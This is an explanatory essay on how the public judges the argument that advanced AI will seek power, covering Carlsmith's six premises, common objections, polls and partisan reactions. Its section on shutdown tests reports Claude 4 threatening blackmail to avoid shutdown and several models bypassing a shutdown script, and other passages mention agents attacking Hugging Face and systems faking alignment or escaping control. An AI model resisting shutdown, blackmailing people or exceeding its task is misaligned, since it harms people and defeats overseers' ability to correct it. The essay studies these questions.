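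Slow institutions also don't make everyone safer. One premise of the rapid-gains argument is that people's ability to test, understand and govern AI won't keep pace with the technology. A government that takes five years to adopt AI may take as long to regulate it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recognize this danger and call for institutional reform and more effort to make society resilient.

Outsiders will be able to check at least part of the forecast. Lifland and colleagues define their milestone as roughly the point at which a company forced to choose would keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world. If AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the forecast will probably have failed.

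## How lay people weigh the argument that AI will seek power

If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, outsiders will be able to see that this has happened, but not whether such systems would try to take power. To judge that, they mostly have to rely on the argument itself. People who reject the argument usually object to a single step. They think that machines don't want anything, that we could switch them off, that corporations are already like this, or that the whole idea is science fiction.

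### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and gave each a probability. His version is the easiest to examine piece by piece, because readers can see exactly where they disagree with him. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what power over people would make possible.

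Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones did. In 2023 a group of superforecasters assessed the same premises, and the last column shows their combined answers.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
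| It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith multiplied the six figures and got about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called his numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

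Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought developers were more likely to build these systems and would find it harder to make them safe. But they doubted that the systems would then do so much damage, or that people would fail to contain it. They put the overall risk at 1%.

Readers can put in their own numbers. Someone who has watched AI improve since 2021 and seen companies compete to sell AI agents might treat the first two premises as settled. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the result is about 10%.

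### Why long chains of premises mislead

Dividing an argument into premises can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot give a ten-premise conclusion more than 35%, however good the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People also find it hard to judge a premise as if the earlier ones had come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, so the next premise should look more likely than it does today. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound.

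Telling an argument as a story can make its conclusion seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations than others gave to a break for any reason. A break for any reason must be at least as likely, but the invasion made the break easier to imagine. Someone who agrees with each step of the power-seeking argument may accept its conclusion for the same reason. Yet if each of five premises is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only 33%.

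Carlsmith tried to check for these effects by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he was deliberately keeping his answers consistent. A better test for an outsider is to write down an overall estimate first, then assign a probability to each premise and multiply them. If the two results are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

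### "Machines don't want anything"

Richard Seymour raises a common objection to Carlsmith's premises about planning and goals when he compares a language model to a thermostat. The premises require only that a system makes plans that lead towards some result, as a chess program does without caring whether it wins. They could therefore hold even if AI wants nothing, and Seymour may well be right about that if wanting requires feelings.

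Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys and considers the risk a reasonable concern, has a more careful version of the objection. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she also starts with a thermostat, but imagines improving it. A better one might control the windows as well as the heating. At the extreme, a system that did everything possible to keep a room at 68 degrees would rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire. Only a system near that extreme would have reason to take over the world, and Grace doubts that customers want one. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

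When Grace wrote this, she could picture most demand being for systems that answer a request and then stop. Companies have since built agents that work on their own for hours, and some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. This makes it much harder to say that AI systems only answer questions, but it doesn't show that they will keep moving towards Grace's extreme. A system with a short task has little use for power, just as someone in a timed chess game has no reason to start saving for lessons.

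Grace also asks why an AI system's goals would be bad enough to matter. People with different values mostly manage to live together. AI learns what human faces look like from examples, and the faces it draws almost always have noses. If it learned human values equally well, the small errors that remained might be harmless. The usual reply is that a system can know what people value without acting on those values, as a swindler does. Developers select systems by how they behave in training, and a system that only appeared to share their goals could behave just as well as one that did. Neither Grace nor Carlsmith claims to know how often training produces such a system.

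### "We could switch it off"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether, if an AI tried to wipe people out, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. According to the argument, people would have several chances to stop before an AI could destroy them. They would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down.

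Swoboda and Uuk's team, which includes an employee of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence. They argue that it could copy itself to other computers, hack its way to weapons or money, and prepare for an attempt to shut it down. Many sceptics will think this reply assumes too much, because it starts with a system that can outwit everyone, including anyone who tries to shut it down.

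A more modest reply is that the people who control the off switch might not want to use it. If a power grid and several banks relied on a system, shutting it down would definitely cause harm, to prevent harm that was only suspected. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after its release, because seizing power too early would risk discovery.

Pinker's checkpoint comes before any of this, but it works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system before they build it, and if all of them hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want nobody to build such a system, but they disagree with Pinker about whether people will hold back without being forced to.

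Carlsmith rightly gives the objection some weight. He thought people would more likely than not avoid losing power for good, even after a trillion dollars of damage. He pointed out that countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and have avoided cloning humans.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the claim that AI systems would resist being switched off. He accepts that staying switched on helps with a wide range of goals. But a system may have several goals, and if one is to respect what people want, resisting shutdown would work against that goal. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. A system built to increase a shop's sales, for example, would do badly if all the customers died. Anyone who uses the power-seeking argument therefore has to say something about which goals AI systems will have and how they will weigh them. Defenders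 can reply that developers don't know how to guarantee that a system will respect human wishes, and that an AI could take control from the customers without killing them.

### Tests that look staged

Researchers have tested what existing models do when someone is about to shut them down. In the best-known test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

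A distrustful reader will notice that Anthropic invented the company, the deadline and the affair in its blackmail test, and then published a frightening story about its own product. This is a fair description. Few offices would present a model with both a threat and a secret it could use as leverage, so the test can't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Staged car crashes don't show how often accidents happen either. The test does show that training had not ruled out blackmail, as the company would have wanted it to.

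In a larger and less dramatic test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Some models bypassed the script and continued with the problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) did so between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

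Thorstad thinks this result gives little reason for fear because staying on would have caused no harm, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance to shutdown came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. The models may simply have treated finishing the problems as part of their instructions.

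That explanation is less comforting than it sounds, because the power-seeking argument holds that a system would resist shutdown to finish its task, even if it had no fear of dying. Schlatter's models behaved this way while working on some mathematics problems. But the DeepMind result does count against the argument's more pessimistic versions, since it suggests that clear instructions can fix the problem in today's models. It should also matter to people who suspect the industry of manufacturing alarm, because researchers at an AI company made the finding less alarming.

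### "The real danger is people"

The Quinnipiac poll in September found that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the argument from human frailty, which builds on this view. Its premises are that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious, and that society already has good reasons to guard against these failings. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers as well.

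The first claim is hard to refute because its defenders can make any example fit it. If researchers in different countries each do something sensible and the combination turns out to be deadly, defenders can say the researchers were careless not to coordinate. But by that standard every technological disaster is due to human frailty, and saying so about AI doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A company that wants to guard against carelessness has to know what its staff should be careful about, which may require studying how an AI system could escape their control. The argument supports ordinary safety rules much better than it supports ignoring unusual dangers.

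Some people who distrust business similarly argue that the world already contains powerful, single-minded entities that nobody fully controls. Grace rewrote the case for AI catastrophe with the word "corporation" in place of "AI." In that version, corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and they gain power because it helps them. Corporations do real damage, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. Grace concludes that anyone making a sound argument about AI has to identify how it differs from corporations.

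Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that corporations differ from AI systems because they consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. An oil company that decided to poison everyone would need thousands of employees to help, and some would refuse or call the police. A company run by AI agents might not have this protection. An outsider who already thinks that corporations are out of control therefore has, if anything, more reason to worry about them replacing employees with AI.

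Another of Grace's objections is harder to answer. She doubts that greater intelligence brings power, which people who fear AI often assume. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of other people's accumulated work. Being clever doesn't give anyone control of society either, and Grace observes that Mensa has little influence in the world. An AI somewhat smarter than any human might therefore achieve little by itself, particularly if people refused to let it own property or hold office. But Grace admits that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at working together. Her point is a good reason to doubt that one brilliant machine could quickly take over, but it is less reassuring about millions of copies that companies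 have already put to work.

### "It's science fiction"

An idea's appearance in fiction is not evidence that it is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before they were built. The idea's presence in fiction may, however, explain why some people find it easy to believe and others find it embarrassing. The comparison with religion is limited in the same way, because failed prophecies count against a forecast only if the forecaster reasons as the prophets did.

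Resemblance to a film affects how people react. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their approval as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified. They began to compare this real event to *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

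The firm was looking for a message in favour of regulation, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding a passage that acknowledged the resemblance to Hollywood. Different people may also have attended. So the incident may not explain the whole shift in opinion, and the summary gives no figures for the size of that shift. The result is still plausible, because people can look up an attack on a named company but have to take Altman's fears on trust.

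### Trying the arguments on the public

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed members of the American public written arguments that AI threatens humanity. They ran four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the project "small and scrappy" and its results very confusing.

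In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading the argument, while 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, brief counterarguments appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. So the same argument could leave people slightly more worried or noticeably less worried, depending on whether they also saw replies to it.

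One of the eleven texts was a control. It had the same heading as the others, which introduced an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates, ahead of two of the serious arguments.

People who called the music text compelling but didn't become more afraid of extinction may have understood it well, because it was a good argument that AI will make music. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the public can't tell an argument from irrelevant text.

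The power-seeking argument raised participants' estimates of the probability of extinction less than the most successful arguments, which were about familiar human problems, such as people using AI to impose a future that others would hate, or AI making weapons easier to build. The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, but this may not mean that quoting surveys fails to persuade the public. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants' estimates before reading anything averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who started at the average therefore had reason to lower their estimate.

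The main poll had about 45 people per argument, so the ranking could easily change if someone repeated the poll. People also gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem like reasonable answers. Because the answer format had a large effect, a rise of 1.3 points is too small to mean much.

People's views shifted more at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or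 a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This audience was not typical. They had come out on a Wednesday evening to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For comparison, the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. The audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. They chose from seven bands, so moving one band near the middle counted as a change of 20 percentage points. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study had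 no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors. The paper acknowledges most of these limits, but a suspicious reader would still want someone else to repeat the study.

The fall among the experts amounts to two people. The pattern among everyone else is stronger. Before the event, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates, which counts against the explanation that those who already knew the arguments heard nothing new. If that were the reason, they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The effect of a persuasive talk may wear off, or further reading may bring people's estimates back down. Or perhaps only unusually anxious newcomers go to such talks. A second survey six months later would help distinguish these explanations.

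The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose more than anyone else's after an hour with one speaker. This is a little worrying, because the beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's research quickly became overconfident.

Larger studies have mostly tested messages rather than arguments. In randomised experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more concerned about catastrophe. The Brussels think tank CFG tested several themes on 1,063 people for *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, and existential risk was the weakest. Neither study shows whether people can tell a good argument about AI from a bad one. The best test would randomly give thousands of people a sound argument, a subtly flawed version of it or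 no argument, and question them again months later.

### When to be moved by neither side

The participants whom no argument moved may have been bored, but they may also have been following a sensible policy. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit stories of planets passing close to the Earth. Alexander found Velikovsky convincing until he read the critics, who were so convincing that he felt foolish for having believed any of it. The replies to the critics changed his mind again. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless on this subject, and that he should ignore the arguments and believe what historians generally believe.

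Likelihood ratios show why the reasoning is sound. Suppose a listener finds the case for a claim convincing 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Being convinced multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so someone who started at 10% should move to about 11%. A better judge, who is convinced by 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, should move from 10% to 25% on finding the same argument convincing. A listener who finds true and false claims equally convincing should not change their estimate at all.

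This policy protects people from skilled persuaders whose claims they can't check. A parent who can't answer a fluent opponent of vaccination is still right to vaccinate. Alexander thought most people behave this way without being told to, and that clever people are in more danger because they trust their ability to follow an argument. An outsider who finds both Soares and Pinker persuasive has learned mainly that both argue well.

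Velikovsky's readers could fall back on the consensus among historians, but there is no such consensus about AI catastrophe. People who ignore both sides are left with whatever they believed before, which may have come from a film or from a feeling that life will go on as usual. Half of the people in the AI Impacts polls put the risk at 11% or more before reading any arguments. Someone who gives that answer and lets no argument change it still has a strong reason to want precautions.

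The policy of distrusting clever arguments also fails when people apply it only to conclusions they dislike. "We can switch it off" is an argument too, and a short argument can be as misleading as a long one. Someone who distrusts Carlsmith's six premises because they sound clever should be equally wary of Pinker's short argument.

Distrust of experts doesn't justify ignoring facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI system that tried to change their minds. An AI told only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments lowered their belief by about 12 points, and did no detectably worse than one told to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Only the version told to persuade without evidence did clearly worse. These people were discussing conspiracy theories,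 not AI, but they had good reason to be on their guard and facts still lowered their belief. For the power-seeking argument, the relevant facts include how models behave when someone tries to shut them down, and whether that behaviour disappears when they are given better instructions.

If people took unfamiliar arguments seriously only after a disaster, they would act on some warnings too late. Few members of the public could have judged the reasoning behind the 1974 warning that CFCs from spray cans could damage the ozone layer, but other chemists checked it step by step. The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica.

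## Political identity and dislike of the proposed remedies

People who hate a proposed remedy may start to doubt the problem it is meant to solve. The 1978 ban on spray cans barely affected most Americans, since they could buy a pump spray or a roll-on instead. A serious attempt to slow AI might be far more disruptive. Depending on who designs it, it could mean a new federal agency, a treaty with China, an exemption from antitrust law or inspectors inside every large data centre, and nearly everyone would hate at least one of these.

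Psychologists use *solution aversion* to mean doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. *Identity-protective reasoning* means judging evidence by whether its conclusion fits the views of one's own group. The two often produce the same opinion, but what would change that opinion depends on which one is responsible. A man who detests federal agencies might have friends who all fear AI. If someone proposed a new agency to control AI, solution aversion would lead him to doubt the danger, while identity-protective reasoning would lead him to believe in it. Proposing export controls instead would remove his reason for doubt without changing his friends' opinions.

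### The founding studies

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, sorts people by two sets of values. *Hierarchical individualists* respect rank and authority and dislike interference with business. *Egalitarian communitarians* want less inequality and more collective responsibility. These values only partly match people's party affiliation.

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked 1,500 Americans to help a friend decide whether the author of a book was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Everyone saw a photograph of the author, a scientist with an excellent degree and a post at a leading university. The researchers varied only what he had written. When he called climate change dangerous, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he called the danger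 uncertain, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. Both groups respected expertise but disagreed about who had it. Anderson's advice to rank experts by their credentials therefore won't resolve many disagreements between people who judge the same credentials so differently.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested whether people doubt climate change because they don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Egalitarian communitarians gave it an average of 7.4 and hierarchical individualists 3.15. People who knew more science and were better with numbers were slightly more worried if they were egalitarian communitarians but slightly less worried if they were hierarchical individualists, so the gap was widest between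 the best-informed members of each group. The gap on nuclear power was also widest between the best-informed.

Kahan and colleagues suggested that this serves people well as individuals. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can greatly affect their friendships. Colleagues may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who reason well can use that skill to defend whatever their friends believe. But the study questioned each person only once and did not measure reasoning directly. The correlations with knowledge were also tiny, at 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, so knowledge accounted for less than 2% of the variation within either group.

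The best-known evidence for solution aversion comes from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014). Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). In one of the paper's four studies, people read a scientific estimate of how much the world would warm and then a proposed remedy. IFLScience reported that 22% of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expected when the remedy was a tax or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

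Liberals reacted similarly in another of the studies, on crime. People who favoured gun control became more sceptical about the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The samples were small, though, and the researchers wanted larger ones.

People can also exaggerate a problem because they like the proposed remedy. In four experiments reported in *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired issues that did not divide Americans by party with liberal or conservative solutions, and the issues became divisive. Some people played down a problem when they disliked its remedy, and others exaggerated one when they favoured its remedy, which the researchers call *solution attraction*. Just as solution aversion may lead opponents of AI regulation to dismiss the warnings, solution attraction may lead people who have long wanted to restrain technology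 companies to believe them too readily.

### Whether the same data fit honest reasoning

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019) that most of this evidence of motivated reasoning has another explanation. People may be trying hard to get the right answer but start from different beliefs about which sources are credible. They will then react differently to the same evidence, even if they aren't trying to protect their identity or existing views.

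A worked example shows how far honest reasoning can go. Suppose a man thinks there is only a 10% chance that climate change is dangerous. He meets a scientist who is equally likely, as far as he knows, to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a pretender, who is right half the time. The scientist says the danger is real. The man should expect a real expert to say this with a probability of

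0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

because the expert might be right about a real danger or wrong about an imaginary one. A pretender would say it with a probability of 0.5. The man's confidence that he is listening to an expert should therefore fall from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. Had the scientist denied the danger, it should have risen to 62%. A woman who starts out 90% sure of the danger should make the opposite adjustments. They will disagree about the scientist much as Kahan's participants did, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Most people would similarly think less of a geographer who put Australia in Europe.

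*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains why two standard experimental designs can't separate these possibilities. In one, researchers keep a study's methods the same but vary whether its reported conclusion is one that a party likes or dislikes. In the other, they attribute the same information to one party or the other. Changing the conclusion or the source affects what participants want to believe, but also what they have reason to believe, because a surprising conclusion or an unreliable source is a reason for doubt.

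The same three researchers used a better design in *Bayesian or Biased?*. They recorded what people believed about a political question, gave them a clue of known reliability, and compared their new beliefs with those required by probability theory. People who scored well on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct beliefs. They should have been further away if they were using their skill to protect their political side.

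Other researchers have struggled to repeat one of Kahan's most famous results. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues had people interpret a table of invented figures on whether a handgun ban reduced crime. Partisans who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it hurt their side. For partisans who were bad with numbers, the difference was 25 points. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists five later papers that did not find the effect, and calls the science "hardly settled". It is therefore unsafe to assume that clever people are the most biased. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that people who reasoned well were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs. They also found that the parties disagreed very little on a wide range of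 contentious scientific issues, which makes climate change look like an exception.

Campbell and Kay's results are harder to explain as honest reasoning, because a carbon tax is not evidence about the temperature. But a Republican who reads a call for a tax may guess that a Democrat wrote the text, and so trust all of it less.

The criticism shows that an outsider who meets someone with the opposite view of AI can't infer from the disagreement alone that the other person is protecting an identity. It doesn't show that people are unbiased. The man in the example reasoned correctly from a starting figure of 10%, but he may have picked up that figure from friends who would have mocked a higher one.

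### The populist right and the anti-corporate left

Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and hosts the podcast *War Room*, is strongly hostile to official experts, but he also thinks AI could be catastrophic. He has told his listeners that the government puts more restrictions on a new nail salon than on "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

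Requiring a consensus is less surprising from someone of Bannon's politics than it looks, because it puts the burden of proof on the companies. He complains that a few rich men whom nobody elected are deciding for the whole species, and that the politicians who should stop them take money from them. A populist can accept this without trusting the companies' forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the companies are endangering everyone, and if they are wrong, the companies are still trying to replace *War Room*'s listeners in their jobs.

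Bernie Sanders reaches much the same position from the left. He argues that billionaires are investing in AI to make themselves richer and more powerful, and that workers will be worse off. In October 2025 his Senate staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They produced the estimate with help from ChatGPT, which is a poor basis for a forecast. When Sanders discusses the loss of human control, he relies on Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The two appeared together at Georgetown University in November 2025.

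Some other critics of the companies reject talk of extinction altogether. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers who had written a well-known critique of language models replied that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They meant exploited workers, stolen data and a growing concentration of power. Their best point is that someone who says an AI might decide to kill people holds the software responsible, when one company chose to build it and another chose to connect it to something dangerous.

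They also called the talk of catastrophe a distraction from present harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about those harms, which is evidence that it doesn't distract the public. It could still distract legislators, who have time to pass only a few laws.

### Enthusiasts, believers and critics of climate alarm

Many technology enthusiasts fear what governments would do to control AI more than they fear AI itself. Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people will die without the cures AI would have found. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel agreed that the world faces existential risks, but said that the usual remedy for them is a single world government. In Thiel's Christian terms, the Antichrist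 would take power today by talking about Armageddon "nonstop".

A reader can take this argument seriously without believing in the Antichrist. A worldwide limit on AI would require a body that could monitor every large computing centre and punish whoever broke the rules. That body could abuse its power and might be impossible to remove. Governments also killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, while no AI has tried to. This is a good argument against careless remedies, but it doesn't show that either danger is small. Most of the rules now under discussion, such as outside inspection of a handful of companies, also fall far short of world government.

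Religious critics tend to think AI companies are wrong about what a human being is. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, warns that a society which turns to AI in place of God is worshipping something it made itself. It says that the theoretical risks deserve attention but that malicious people are a more pressing danger. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases and opposing smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control". They accepted a central premise of the power-seeking argument. Believers can also fairly say that whether anyone *should* build a mind greater than our own is a moral question, on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority.

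Writers who have spent years attacking climate alarm tend to find AI alarm familiar. They think they see the same pattern, in which experts predict disaster, gain funding and attention from it, and call for more government. *The Spectator*'s claim that AI alarm has replaced climate alarm rests on this pattern. These writers' best model may be Bjørn Lomborg's *False Alarm* (2020), which accepts that people are warming the planet but argues that panic leads governments to adopt policies that cost more than they are worth. A similar argument about AI would count the medicines and economic growth that a slowdown would delay.

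These writers often object to forecasts that rely on theory instead of observation. This objection was weak against climate change forecasts, because scientists had more than a century of temperature records and their projections were fairly accurate. It is stronger against forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there is no comparable record to base them on.

Bannon, Sanders, Thiel and the two evangelicals all accept that AI could be extremely dangerous, and they all distrust some part of the AI establishment. They disagree mainly about who should be in charge. An outsider can therefore reject every remedy the companies have proposed and still believe the warning. It may help to imagine a different remedy for the same danger. Someone who hates regulation could ask whether the power-seeking argument would seem more plausible if the remedy were to make AI companies pay in full for any damage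 they cause. Someone who hates corporations could ask whether it would seem less plausible if the only remedy were to hand all advanced AI to the Pentagon.

### How partisan the danger of AI has become

In a June 2026 online survey of 1,007 likely American voters, voters of both parties gave similar answers about controlling AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which ran the survey, favours regulating advanced AI. The table shows the share of each party that supported selected measures.

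| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Safety standards led by government, not companies | 67% | 61% |
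| Coordination with other countries on standards | 55% | 49% |
| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

The parties differed most over remedies that matched familiar political divisions. Republicans were keener on export controls and national security, and Democrats on government-led standards and international cooperation. We would expect this pattern if solution aversion were at an early stage, when people disagree about the remedies but not yet about the risk. However, the sample included only about 339 Republicans, so a gap of five or six points could easily be chance.

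The wording probably encouraged agreement. Few people will oppose an off switch when a pollster mentions no drawbacks. The question about Congress also combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it, so it can't identify people who accept the danger but dislike the remedy. In other questions, the AI Policy Institute made people choose between rival policies, and they preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. But it described the standards as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which made them easy to like.

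Only 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, although Trump had signed an order against state AI laws six months earlier. This result is harder to attribute to wording. Voters usually follow their leader more closely when an issue has become part of their party's identity.

Gaps are wider in polls that measure how strongly people feel. In the institute's survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov found a 24-point gap over whether the risks are "very serious". The questions differ, so these results don't show a change over time. The best evidence of change is YouGov's question about AI ending humanity, which it asked in 2023 and again in September 2026. The gap there opened because liberals became more afraid, not because conservatives became less afraid. Liberals may have been responding to the evidence, to Trump's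 alliance with parts of the industry, or to both.

### Making Coxon a partisan

Within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, people were assigning him to a political party. On 10 September, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) tied the warnings to a push for new regulations, and the conservative site Legal Insurrection filed the article under "corruption" and "democrats". The same day, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) with "Democrat Party" and "Bernie Sanders" among its keywords. Meanwhile, *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’* (Queally, 2026), on the left-wing site Common Dreams, had presented Coxon's warning as an argument against companies that care too much about winning.

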